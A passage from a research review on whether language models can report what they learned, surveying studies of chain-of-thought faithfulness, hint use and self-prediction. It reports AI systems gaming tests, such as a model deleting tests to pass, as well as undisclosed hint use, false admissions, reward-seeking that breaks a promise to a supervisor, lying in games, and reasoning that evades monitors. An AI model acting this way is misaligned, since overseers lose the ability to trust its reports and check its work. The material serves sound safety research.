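Models do sometimes state the behaviours they learn for reward, however. Biddulph discusses an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When OpenAI rewarded only the result, the model learned to state this plan openly and briefly. It began writing long, apparently sincere attempts at the problem only after OpenAI also penalised any visible mention of cheating. This model may have differed from the loan model because a model about to delete a test will naturally write that it is going to, even before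 reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes sometimes, developers could first teach the model to acknowledge such influences. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (see "Training models to report, and what audits can conclude").

### A model trained to hide its use of hints

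In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar (2026) examined the internals of a model with an unstated strategy. They used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning. The model answered 98% of the questions correctly with hints and 38% without, and its reasoning never mentioned a hint. Because they set out to build a model that would exploit hints silently, its silence is little evidence of what reward does by itself.

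Their experiment is more informative about detection. They applied tools that reconstruct the original Gemma's activations from simpler features to the trained model. Where the reconstruction failed, training had presumably added new computation. The failures were mostly in layers 20 to 23, and two features that were inactive in the original model were active in the trained model on every prompt tested.

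But the tools could not distinguish reading hints from harmless changes in answer format. The signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change. The pattern of failures was also nearly the same for correct and wrong hints (correlation 0.971). Singhal and Kumar take this as proof of a concealment mechanism that ignores the hint's content, but a change in format would also be the same for both kinds of hint.

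### Five forbidden ingredients

Agarwal's recipe experiment directly compares reward with imitation as ways to train Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. For imitation, Agarwal had the model write recipes for 900 dishes, automatically replaced the five ingredients (butter became olive oil, for example) and trained the model on the results. For reward, Agarwal scored each recipe by the share of the five ingredients it left out. Agarwal did not tell the model about a rule in either case. Agarwal expected reward to preserve more of the model's ability to report the behaviour, because the model would have to work out what raised its score.

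The results on 100 new dishes went the other way:

| Measure | Untrained | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists none of the five among the ingredients it would use | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Lists at least one among those a professional chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Number of the five that it names as ones it would avoid | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Names at least one when told that it was trained to avoid some | 65% | 19% | 19% |

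The second row shows why the third is hard to interpret. A model that only lacked knowledge of its own habit would still say that French chefs cook with butter. But after reward training, the model named any of the five words for a chef in only 14% of dishes. The reward penalised these words anywhere in a recipe, and the model seems to have learned to avoid writing them at all. It would have to write those same words to report the rule. The experiment therefore shows that the model suppresses some words, but not that it lacks knowledge of itself.

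The untrained model is also an odd baseline because it had no rule to report, so whenever it named an ingredient it would avoid, the report was false. The 65% in the last row shows how readily it went along with a suggestion. The drop from 0.48 to 0.07 therefore compares false reports by the untrained model with missing reports by the trained one. No model could score close to 5, because the question asked which ingredients of a traditional version of the dish the model would leave out, and few dishes contain all five.

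Agarwal then argues that the model has access to the rule but can't list it on request. When asked which ingredients it would personally use in a dish, the model correctly predicted whether each of the five would appear in its own recipe 87.8% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient would be right 77.4% of the time, and the best probe of the model's activations reached 83.8%. On this reading, the model can describe instances of its behaviour but not the rule behind them. The loan model might similarly be able to say what it would decide about a given Canadian, but not that it favours Canadians.

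These figures are inconsistent. The 77.4% baseline is based on recipes that left out garlic only 19% of the time, but a model that leaves all five ingredients out of about 90% of its dishes must leave garlic out of at least that many. Whatever produced these recipes was not following the rule, so the 87.8% figure cannot show that a model that follows the rule knows what it does. It may mostly reflect knowledge of which dishes call for garlic. Agarwal acknowledges that knowledge of cuisines could explain the probe's advantage over the baseline, and that the same problem affects the model's predictions.

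Agarwal also mixed 20 examples in which the model lists all five forbidden ingredients into the imitation data. The model still named an average of only 0.16 ingredients as avoided. The examples did help with one form of the question: when told that it had been trained to avoid some ingredients, the model named at least one for 43% of the dishes, up from 19%. Compliance fell from 90% to 78%. Another attempt rewarded the model for leaving the ingredients out when speaking for itself and including them when speaking for a chef. The model then included them almost everywhere, perhaps because one reward encouraged the same words that the other discouraged.

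A fairer test would put the word in the question, so that the model could report its rule by answering yes or no. The experimenter could ask "Do you cook with butter?" and then ask the same question about permitted ingredients such as onions.

### Admissions that drift from run to run

An experiment with a single training run can also mislead. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, started from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that fine-tuning had already taught to admit failure on Countdown puzzles. They then rewarded it only for solving the puzzles, and repeated this training 20 times. The trained models were about equally good at the task, solving 34% to 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. When they did not admit a failure, they either said nothing about it or presented the wrong answer as correct.

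The average admission rate changed little, from 68% before the reinforcement learning to 63% after, and half of the runs ended above the starting model's rate and half below. This resembles the random drift of the weight *b* in the two-weight model, but the drift is much larger here because small differences early in training affect the text the model later learns from.

Tiny differences in training were enough to produce large differences in admission rates. Feng and colleagues kept the random seed and data the same and changed only how the software divided each batch of examples, which alters the rounding of numbers. Admission rates then ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating a run with identical settings produced an identical model. In another test, they continued training ten times from the same half-trained model, varying only the random sampling of outputs. In the most extreme of eight such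 sets, the final rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

The result does not seem specific to honesty. Models were also trained to write "Thanks for the question" in some answers, with nothing in the prompt to determine when. The phrase ended up in anywhere from 0% to 90% of answers. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of the 20 runs still followed the marker perfectly at the end of training.

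Training also puts some systematic pressure against admissions. An honest admission can appear only in a failed attempt, and failed attempts earn less reward, so the policy gradient makes both the failure and the admission less likely. In a small pilot, shielding the admission from this effect raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points on average, but larger experiments did not show that shielding reliably reduces the differences between runs.

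Inserting the paragraph break that usually precedes an admission made some models that had stayed silent more likely to make one. Adding a message that the answer was wrong had no greater effect. Feng and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether a silent model had recognised its error, but its silence evidently depended partly on the format.

In the loan experiments, the small rises and falls in how often the model cited age or education could be partly drift of this kind, but it would take repeated runs to tell. Drift is a less plausible explanation for why the model left out nationality, since it did not cite nationality to begin with.

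Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising departures from the starting model on failed attempts. The standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 19 to 9 percentage points, though the small model then solved fewer puzzles. However, such a penalty preserves whatever the starting model does, so it keeps admissions in a model that already makes them but would also keep the loan model silent about nationality. Among the other models tested, OLMo-2-1B varied even more than Qwen, but smaller tests on Gemma and Phi models did not show a large spread.

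### Finding a motive without asking

An auditor may still be able to infer a model's motive from its behaviour when the model's own account is unreliable. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the study in which later versions of o3 sided more with their grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

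Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well as a test, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Its choice looked like loyalty to users, but it was seeking the graders' reward, which was the motive under investigation.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and style guides, which describe the preferences of different authorities without describing how any AI behaves. One copy of the model learned from them that graders prefer a compact way of building lists in code and that users prefer an explicit loop. Another copy learned the reverse. Both then did ordinary programming tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used the compact form:

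gap = rate when graders want it and users don't − rate when users want it and graders don't

A positive gap means the model's behaviour matches the grader's preference. Most comparisons use the log-odds of the rates, so that habits that start out very common or very rare can still show an effect.

The documents need to describe two authorities with opposing preferences. In early trials they described only one, and models attributed its preference to others too. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership also wanted it. With this change, the method correctly identified whom each of three test models had been trained to please.

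Another test of o3 used a conflict with more at stake. The model had promised its supervisor to be honest, but could complete a programming task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

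This evidence does not show that o3 was unable to report its motive, and o3 often stated the choice explicitly in its reasoning. On other tests of reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of the transcripts, therefore, the model took an action aimed at the grader without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

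Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from Anthropic's models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed behaviour and lowered the reward earned in training, which gives auditors causal evidence that the representation affected behaviour.

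The same method could show why the loan model prefers Norwegians. The auditor would teach one copy of the model that the bank's scoring favours Norwegians while regulators favour Danes, and teach another copy the reverse. A fitness-seeker would change whom it approves, while a kludge with a fixed preference for Norwegians would not. However, the auditor has to think of a motive before testing for it, and the method cannot distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from a schemer that seeks it as a means to another goal.

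### Reward, size or the kind of behaviour

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (Ryd, 2026) offers evidence on whether reward training causes models' inability to report what they have learned. Ryd taught Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b an invented game on a four-by-four board, in which a piece can capture only from certain "hot" squares. Imitation training showed the models the best moves without any reasoning, while reward training let them reason before each move. Both methods taught the models to play, but neither enabled them to state the rules. After reward training, Llama made up false rules and gpt-oss-20b still said it did not know the game. The game has only 480 positions, so the models might have memorised moves, in which case they would have had no rule to report.

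Models can thus fail to report behaviour they learned by imitation, as also happened in the recipe experiment, and can report behaviour they learned through reward, as OpenAI's test-deleting model did. Reward does seem to have reduced Llama's ability to name ingredients more than imitation did, but that was because the reward targeted the words themselves. The most direct comparison would be to reward a model for risky choices and then ask about its attitude to risk, but none of these studies does this.

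Model size is harder to rule out as an explanation. The models that did not report their strategies mostly had between one and eight billion parameters, while Betley and colleagues used the much larger GPT-4o. But gpt-oss-20b could not describe the game, even though the smaller Gemma 3 12B could describe its learned attitude to risk. This comparison is inexact because gpt-oss-20b uses only part of its network for each token. The small adapters used in some of these experiments are unlikely to be the cause, since Bozoukov and colleagues got accurate reports from an adapter with a single direction.

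The kind of behaviour explains more of the pattern. A taste for risk can be a constant shift in a model's activations, which models can often describe, though Kutsyk and Zieliński note that triggers weaken the effect. But a preference for Canadian loan applicants has to push the model towards approving some applicants and rejecting others. A commenter on the loan study similarly argued that a model probably has an internal direction for unsafe code that training can leave switched on, but none as simple for favouring Canadians. Commenting on Ryd's experiment, Biddulph offered a version of the persona theory, in which a taste for risk belongs to a familiar type of person but knowledge of an invented game's rules does not. o3's reward-seeking also fits this explanation, since pleasing a grader is a general tendency that people can easily describe.

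Another, plainer difference is that Betley and colleagues asked their models about themselves, while Arditi and colleagues read the reasoning that came with each decision. The loan prompt requested an explanation of one applicant's case, but nobody in that study asked the model which applicants it tends to favour. The experimenters had already trained one model to favour Canadians and another to favour Americans, which is the pair needed to control for guessing. If each model named the group it favours when asked in a new conversation, then the models would be able to report a strategy that they leave unsaid when explaining their loan decisions.

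## Reasoning and explanations compared with what models did

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew what a model should report because they had trained the behaviour into it. Other researchers study released models without first training a behaviour into them. They have to find out what caused an answer, by changing the input or tracing the model's computation, before they can check whether the model's explanation mentions that cause. If it doesn't, the model may have been unable to report the cause, may have given the sort of explanation people usually give, or may have concealed the cause.

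### Hints that change the answer

Turpin and colleagues introduced the most widely used test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added a biasing feature to reasoning problems, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, or an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these features changed the models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. This could not happen if a question affected the answer only through the written reasoning. The commentary *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* says the experiment rejects that simple picture.

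*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. The models answered each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Another was the answer in fake metadata, and a third was a message that gave the answer and stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system. The hint counted as an influence if the model changed its answer to the hinted option. Models also change answers by chance, so Chen and colleagues corrected for this using the rate of switches to non-hinted options. They then checked whether the chain of thought disclosed the hint.

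Anthropic reported that, in its own tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that disclosed it, so the models were not omitting hints to save space. Further reinforcement learning on hard mathematics and coding problems raised Claude's disclosure rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

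Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found a disclosure in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and were only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. To explain the increase, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the judge used a broader definition of disclosure.

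The choice of judge certainly matters. Young also scored the same cases by a second method, which counted any response containing certain key phrases as a disclosure and sent the rest to a panel of three models:

| Hint | Cases | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
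| Metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude counted only about half of these cases as disclosure, because its criterion was that the reasoning depend on the hint. No single current disclosure rate therefore exists, although open models now seem to disclose hints more often than not. Newer closed models still follow hints too, but outsiders can see only a summary of most of these models' reasoning, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those of open models.

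These models could mention the hints, which were in the prompt, and often did. They may still have failed to recognise the hints' effect, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could see where the stockings lay but did not recognise that position affected their choice. If models were concealing their use of hints, they should disclose the most disreputable ones least often. DeepSeek-R1 did so in the original test, disclosing unauthorised-access hints only 19% of the time. But Claude disclosed these hints 41% of the time, more than its average across hints, and in Young's test they had the highest disclosure rate of any kind. Young's version told the model to use the information, which may have prompted it to mention doing so.

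The lowest rate of acknowledgement was for a hint that the model had given the same answer before, which is not shameful to admit. This fits a habit of giving plausible explanations, because people normally defend an answer by discussing the subject. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A helpful hint leads to an answer that the model can defend on its merits.

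Young searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for key words related to the hint. About 87.5% of the chains of thought contained them, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one answer, not to explain what had influenced them, and a short answer to an exam question does not usually list influences. Whatever the reason for the omission, a model that wrote about the hint in its reasoning was able to mention it.

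*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests may mistake an incomplete explanation for an unfaithful one, because a network's computation is spread over many parallel parts and any account of it in words has to leave things out. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a falsehood. But a bank's auditor still needs to know if an applicant's nationality affected a loan model's decision, even if everything the model wrote about the applicant's debts was true.

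### Opposite questions with the same answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with ordinary questions that had no artificial hints added. They wrote 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", on topics such as film release dates and the locations of places. They removed pairs where the same answer to both questions could make sense, then had 15 models answer each question ten times, reasoning step by step.

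For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In its reasoning, the model wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and it correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

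In other cases, a model changed the facts instead of the argument, giving the same film different release dates depending on which film the question named first. Each answer looks reasonable by itself, as do the loan model's remarks about surpluses and deficits.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions, such as those about which book is shorter, had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5%. And the correct answer to the question it did worse on had to be the opposite of the one it leaned towards.

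By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4% and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short allowance for reasoning, was unfaithful on two pairs. More reasoning did not always help Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the short allowance, it sometimes declined to answer for lack of information, but with the longest one it invented reasons for a yes or a no. All these models are now old, and given the low rates for reasoning models, this particular fault may be rare in their successors.

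The order of the names might affect which facts a model recalls, and the answer might then follow honestly from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they think rationalisation is more likely because the errors lean consistently one way, and because probes could partly predict this bias from the model's activations before it had written any reasoning. The probe result shows that the bias is present before the reasoning, but the answer may not yet be fixed, since an early bias could also work by influencing which facts the model recalls.

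The models had no evident reason to conceal a leaning towards answering no to questions about geography, and they may well have been unable to report it. The leaning is a pattern across many questions, and each conversation contained only one. In that respect it resembles the rates that Blandfort and Pawar think no single run of a network represents. A model shown its two answers side by side could probably spot the contradiction, but it would need no self-knowledge to do so. Arcuschin and colleagues compared the models' reasoning with their answers, which doesn't show what the models would have said if asked about their leanings.

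### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with the computation that produced its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers without writing out any steps. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features activate which others on the way to the answer. They tested such traces by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

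For 36 + 59, the trace has two paths that run in parallel:

- A rough path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92.
- An exact path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 feed into one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

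The paths then combine. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Claude's answer.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same kinds of features. The explanation is partly right, since the network does look up what 6 and 9 make. But neither path carries a 1, and the network uses its rough estimate to get the tens digit instead.

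The feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic exercises, such as when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The 6 came from the volume number and the 9 from the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

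Other models seem to add in related ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of features in Llama 3.1 8B. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of neurons that compute the units, tens and hundreds digits in parallel. Altering the units group changed only the units digit.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures a small fraction of what the model does. The swaps make it likely that the paths they found are real, but the method could in principle have missed others, including a carrying mechanism.

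The model probably wasn't concealing its method, because it had nothing to gain by doing so. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process that produced these paths. This explains why the model would give the schoolbook account whether or not it had access to its own method. To show that it lacks access, researchers would have to try harder to elicit the right answer, for instance by offering both methods as options or by training it to report its method on other kinds of problem. The question was also ambiguous, since "how did you get that?" is often a request to justify the result.

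The example also differs from the loan model because Claude's explanation misdescribed its internal procedure, not a pattern in its behaviour. Carrying and the two-path method give the same sum, so an auditor who saw only the answers could not tell which one Claude had used, except perhaps from its mistakes. This leaves open whether Claude could describe a regular pattern in its behaviour. People can't describe the computation they use to catch a ball, but they can say that they tend to catch with the right hand.

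Models' explanations sometimes match their computation. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude worked on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude said it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. The missing trace is only weak evidence that Claude didn't do the calculation, because the method misses so much, but the backward reasoning is positive evidence that Claude built its explanation to fit the answer.

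### Deception with and without a stated plan

Models in strategic games sometimes mislead other players. A model that first writes down its intention to do so has evidently reported its strategy, at least to anyone who can read its private notes. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had language models play repeated games in which each agent stated a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then acted. When agents broke their word, they had usually planned to do so in private, and in the games with the most deception this was true of over 90% of broken announcements.

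But because this protocol requires a plan, an agent that would otherwise have said something false spontaneously has to decide in advance, which makes the falsehood look premeditated. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues therefore placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement where they gathered resources and talked freely. The prompts gave the agents goals through a story and did not mention deception or strategy.

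The agents still deceived each other, and those with fully aligned goals did so more often (28.7% of messages) than competing agents (21.7%). The gap was much larger when measured per opportunity to deceive, because competing agents stopped talking and hoarded resources. Impulsive rounds outnumbered premeditated ones by about four to one among aligned agents, and the ratio was reversed among competing agents. Premeditated rounds seldom contained a planned lie. Depending on the agents' goals, 61% to 93% of these rounds had no deceptive message, because the agents had planned to withhold something.

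So agents don't always state a plan before they deceive when the protocol no longer prompts them for one. But the models and games changed along with the protocol, so comparing these results with the earlier games can't isolate the protocol's effect. Competing agents also still planned in about 80% of the rounds that Shi and colleagues classified.

The planned silences are ordinary concealment from the other players. The researchers could identify the plans, so these agents had a strategy and put it into words. The impulsive rounds are harder to interpret. An agent may have had an intention it did not write down, or it may have produced a convenient falsehood without first deciding to, in which case it had no plan to report. One way to investigate would be to ask the agent right afterwards whether its message was true and why it sent it.

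Another approach is to look for deception in the model's activations. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave 38 models an invented transcript of a party game. The model plays a hidden faction leader, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. It will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models lied at least once, but each had only two to 30 trials, so the results are weak evidence of how often any of them lies.

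DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined a Gemma model using automatically labelled features. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive in most of the lies, but one labelled as secrecy in interactions was reliably active. They also turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying about its role. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

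The findings do not establish that the models lied without representing the lie. An automatic label is a guess based on the texts that activate a feature, and a feature that responds to stories about betrayal may not activate when the model itself says something false. The active secrecy feature suggests that something relevant was present. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary and acknowledge that the labels may be at fault.

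They had more success with unlabelled features in a test on insider trading, where the overall pattern of activations separated responses that made the illegal trade from refusals. But the features that differed most between the two groups concerned topics such as securities regulation and code for executing trades. These features may have detected that a response was about placing an order, which an auditor could see from the text.

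Inability is the least likely explanation for the lies in the party game, because the prompt stated the model's role and the model needed only to repeat it. The model lied because the game rewarded lying. This is the clearest case of concealment among these studies, although players of the game expect bluffing. A researcher could check whether the model was able to report its role by asking about it outside the game.

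### When a task needs written reasoning

In most hint tests, the model could have picked the hinted option without writing any reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests that a model may find it harder to leave out its real reasons on a task it can't do without a chain of thought. Emmons and colleagues developed this idea in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). The text may only rationalise an answer the network has already computed when the task is easy, but on a hard task the network needs the text to store intermediate results, which a reader can then see.

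*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends thinking of the chain of thought more as a scratchpad for tasks that need planning or memory than as the model's account of itself. On this view, developers should ask whether the text contains enough information to monitor a model in practice, which is a lower standard than a complete account of every decision.

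Dhoot tested 11 models from six families in a partial replication of Emmons and colleagues' work. The models often followed simple hints without disclosing them, but when using a hint required a computation, they followed it at close to the baseline rate. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) found that a monitor reading the reasoning detected an irrelevant influence in 12% of the choices that the influence had changed. The detection rate was 51% when acting on the influence required several steps of inference.

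That still leaves about half undetected. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, explain how an influence can stay hidden even when the task needs reasoning. In one of their experiments, Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid conditions from patient records, choosing among ten possibilities. They sampled many responses to the same record with and without one detail, such as the patient's sex, and calculated:

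R = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Here *p*₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the detail in the record, and *p*₀ is the share without it. If the model is right 50% of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, R is 0.2, so the detail must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. A model that discloses its influences should mention the detail at least that often.

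Bürger and colleagues then kept only the cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis if it had to answer at once, so it could not have settled on the answer first and rationalised it afterwards. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never presented either as part of its reasoning. A second language model judged whether it had done so, and agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 93% of the time.

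They also tested how the patient's sex influenced the answer. They took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, cut it off where the model's answer had settled, and added the sex to the record while keeping the reasoning fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect. The patient's sex therefore acts mostly by changing the reasoning the model writes before its diagnosis, just as nationality slanted the reasoning in Arditi and colleagues' loan experiment, although here nobody trained the model to do it.

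Sex is a legitimate consideration in medicine, so the model had little reason to hide its influence. The model may be unable to report a slight tilt spread over many steps from within a single response, because noticing it would require comparing its reasoning with what it would have written about a patient of the other sex. But Bürger and colleagues examined only the reasoning and did not ask the model whether sex affects its diagnoses. They tested models with at most 31 billion parameters, and their measure treats any influence of this size as important enough to mention.

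They conclude that the text will reliably reveal a factor only when the task requires many consecutive steps of reasoning about that factor, not just reasoning in general. They think Emmons and colleagues' tests very likely met this condition. The loan model's preference for Norwegians would not, because it can bias how the model assesses debts and income without any step devoted to nationality. By contrast, to follow a rule of approving Norwegians only until they make up 30% of the month's loans, the model would have to keep count, and would probably need to do so in writing.

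## Whether models predict themselves better than outsiders can

A correct self-description is weak evidence of self-knowledge if an outsider could have given it too. Researchers therefore compare a model's predictions about its own behaviour with an outsider's. The outsider may know only how similar models usually behave, or may also have a record of what this model did. If the outsider predicts as well as the model does, the model has shown no privileged access, however accurate its predictions are.

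### An accurate description that anyone could give

Suppose the auditor asks the loan model how often it approves applicants from each of six groups. The auditor also asks another company's model, which has never seen the loan model's decisions, to estimate the same rates.

| Finances | Nationality | Actual approval rate | Loan model's estimate | Outsider's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Norwegian | 95% | 90% | 90% |
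| Strong | Other | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Middling | Norwegian | 85% | 75% | 70% |
| Middling | Other | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Weak | Norwegian | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| Weak | Other | 35% | 45% | 50% |

The loan model estimates its own approval rates no better than an outsider does. Both sets of estimates have a correlation of 0.85 with the actual rates and miss them by 10 percentage points on average. General knowledge of lending could explain this accuracy, since anyone who has it expects approvals to fall as finances get worse. But that knowledge wouldn't lead anyone to expect the model to approve Norwegians 10 to 25 points more often, as it does, and neither set of estimates reflects this preference.

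As with Park and colleagues' trivia questions, a model can score well by always giving the same answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) therefore subtracts the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the overall distribution of the model's behaviour. Current models beat this predictor by a limited margin and still make simple mistakes. In one arithmetic problem, a misleading sentence changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, but both models predicted that it would not change their answers.

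If a model beats the dummy baseline, its predictions contain information about particular cases, but another model might get the same information by reading the prompt. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the scores of three families of open models, but when they compared models, they found no consistent sign that the improvement came from privileged access.

### A rival trained on the same record

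In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave the outsider a record of the model's behaviour. They collected a model's answers to short prompts, such as requests to complete a sentence from Wikipedia or continue a series of numbers. In a separate conversation, they quoted a prompt and asked the model to predict a property of its answer, such as the second character or whether the answer would be an even number. The model had to reply without a chain of thought.

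Without training, models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned a model, M1, on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a different model, M2, on the same number and mix of questions about M1. Both had to predict M1's answers on six datasets that the training had not included:

| Model predicted | Its own accuracy before training | Its own accuracy after training | Rival's accuracy after training |
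|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model and general skill alone should have favoured it. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since in a separate analysis GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested, predicted itself only 0.8 points better than other models did.

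M1's predictions also partly reflected how its answers vary. If a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a well-calibrated prediction gives the second letter "a" a probability of 70%. On such questions, training Llama on its own behaviour cut its calibration error from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it on another model's behaviour cut the error only to 21.3. The training answers contained no probabilities, so the probabilities Llama gave must have come from another source. The effect was weaker for Llama on other properties.

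In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This new training included no questions about what the model would do. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only been repeating memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour. As in Betley and colleagues' experiments, the model's reports changed with its behaviour even though nobody had described the change to it, but it still predicted most of the changed answers wrongly.

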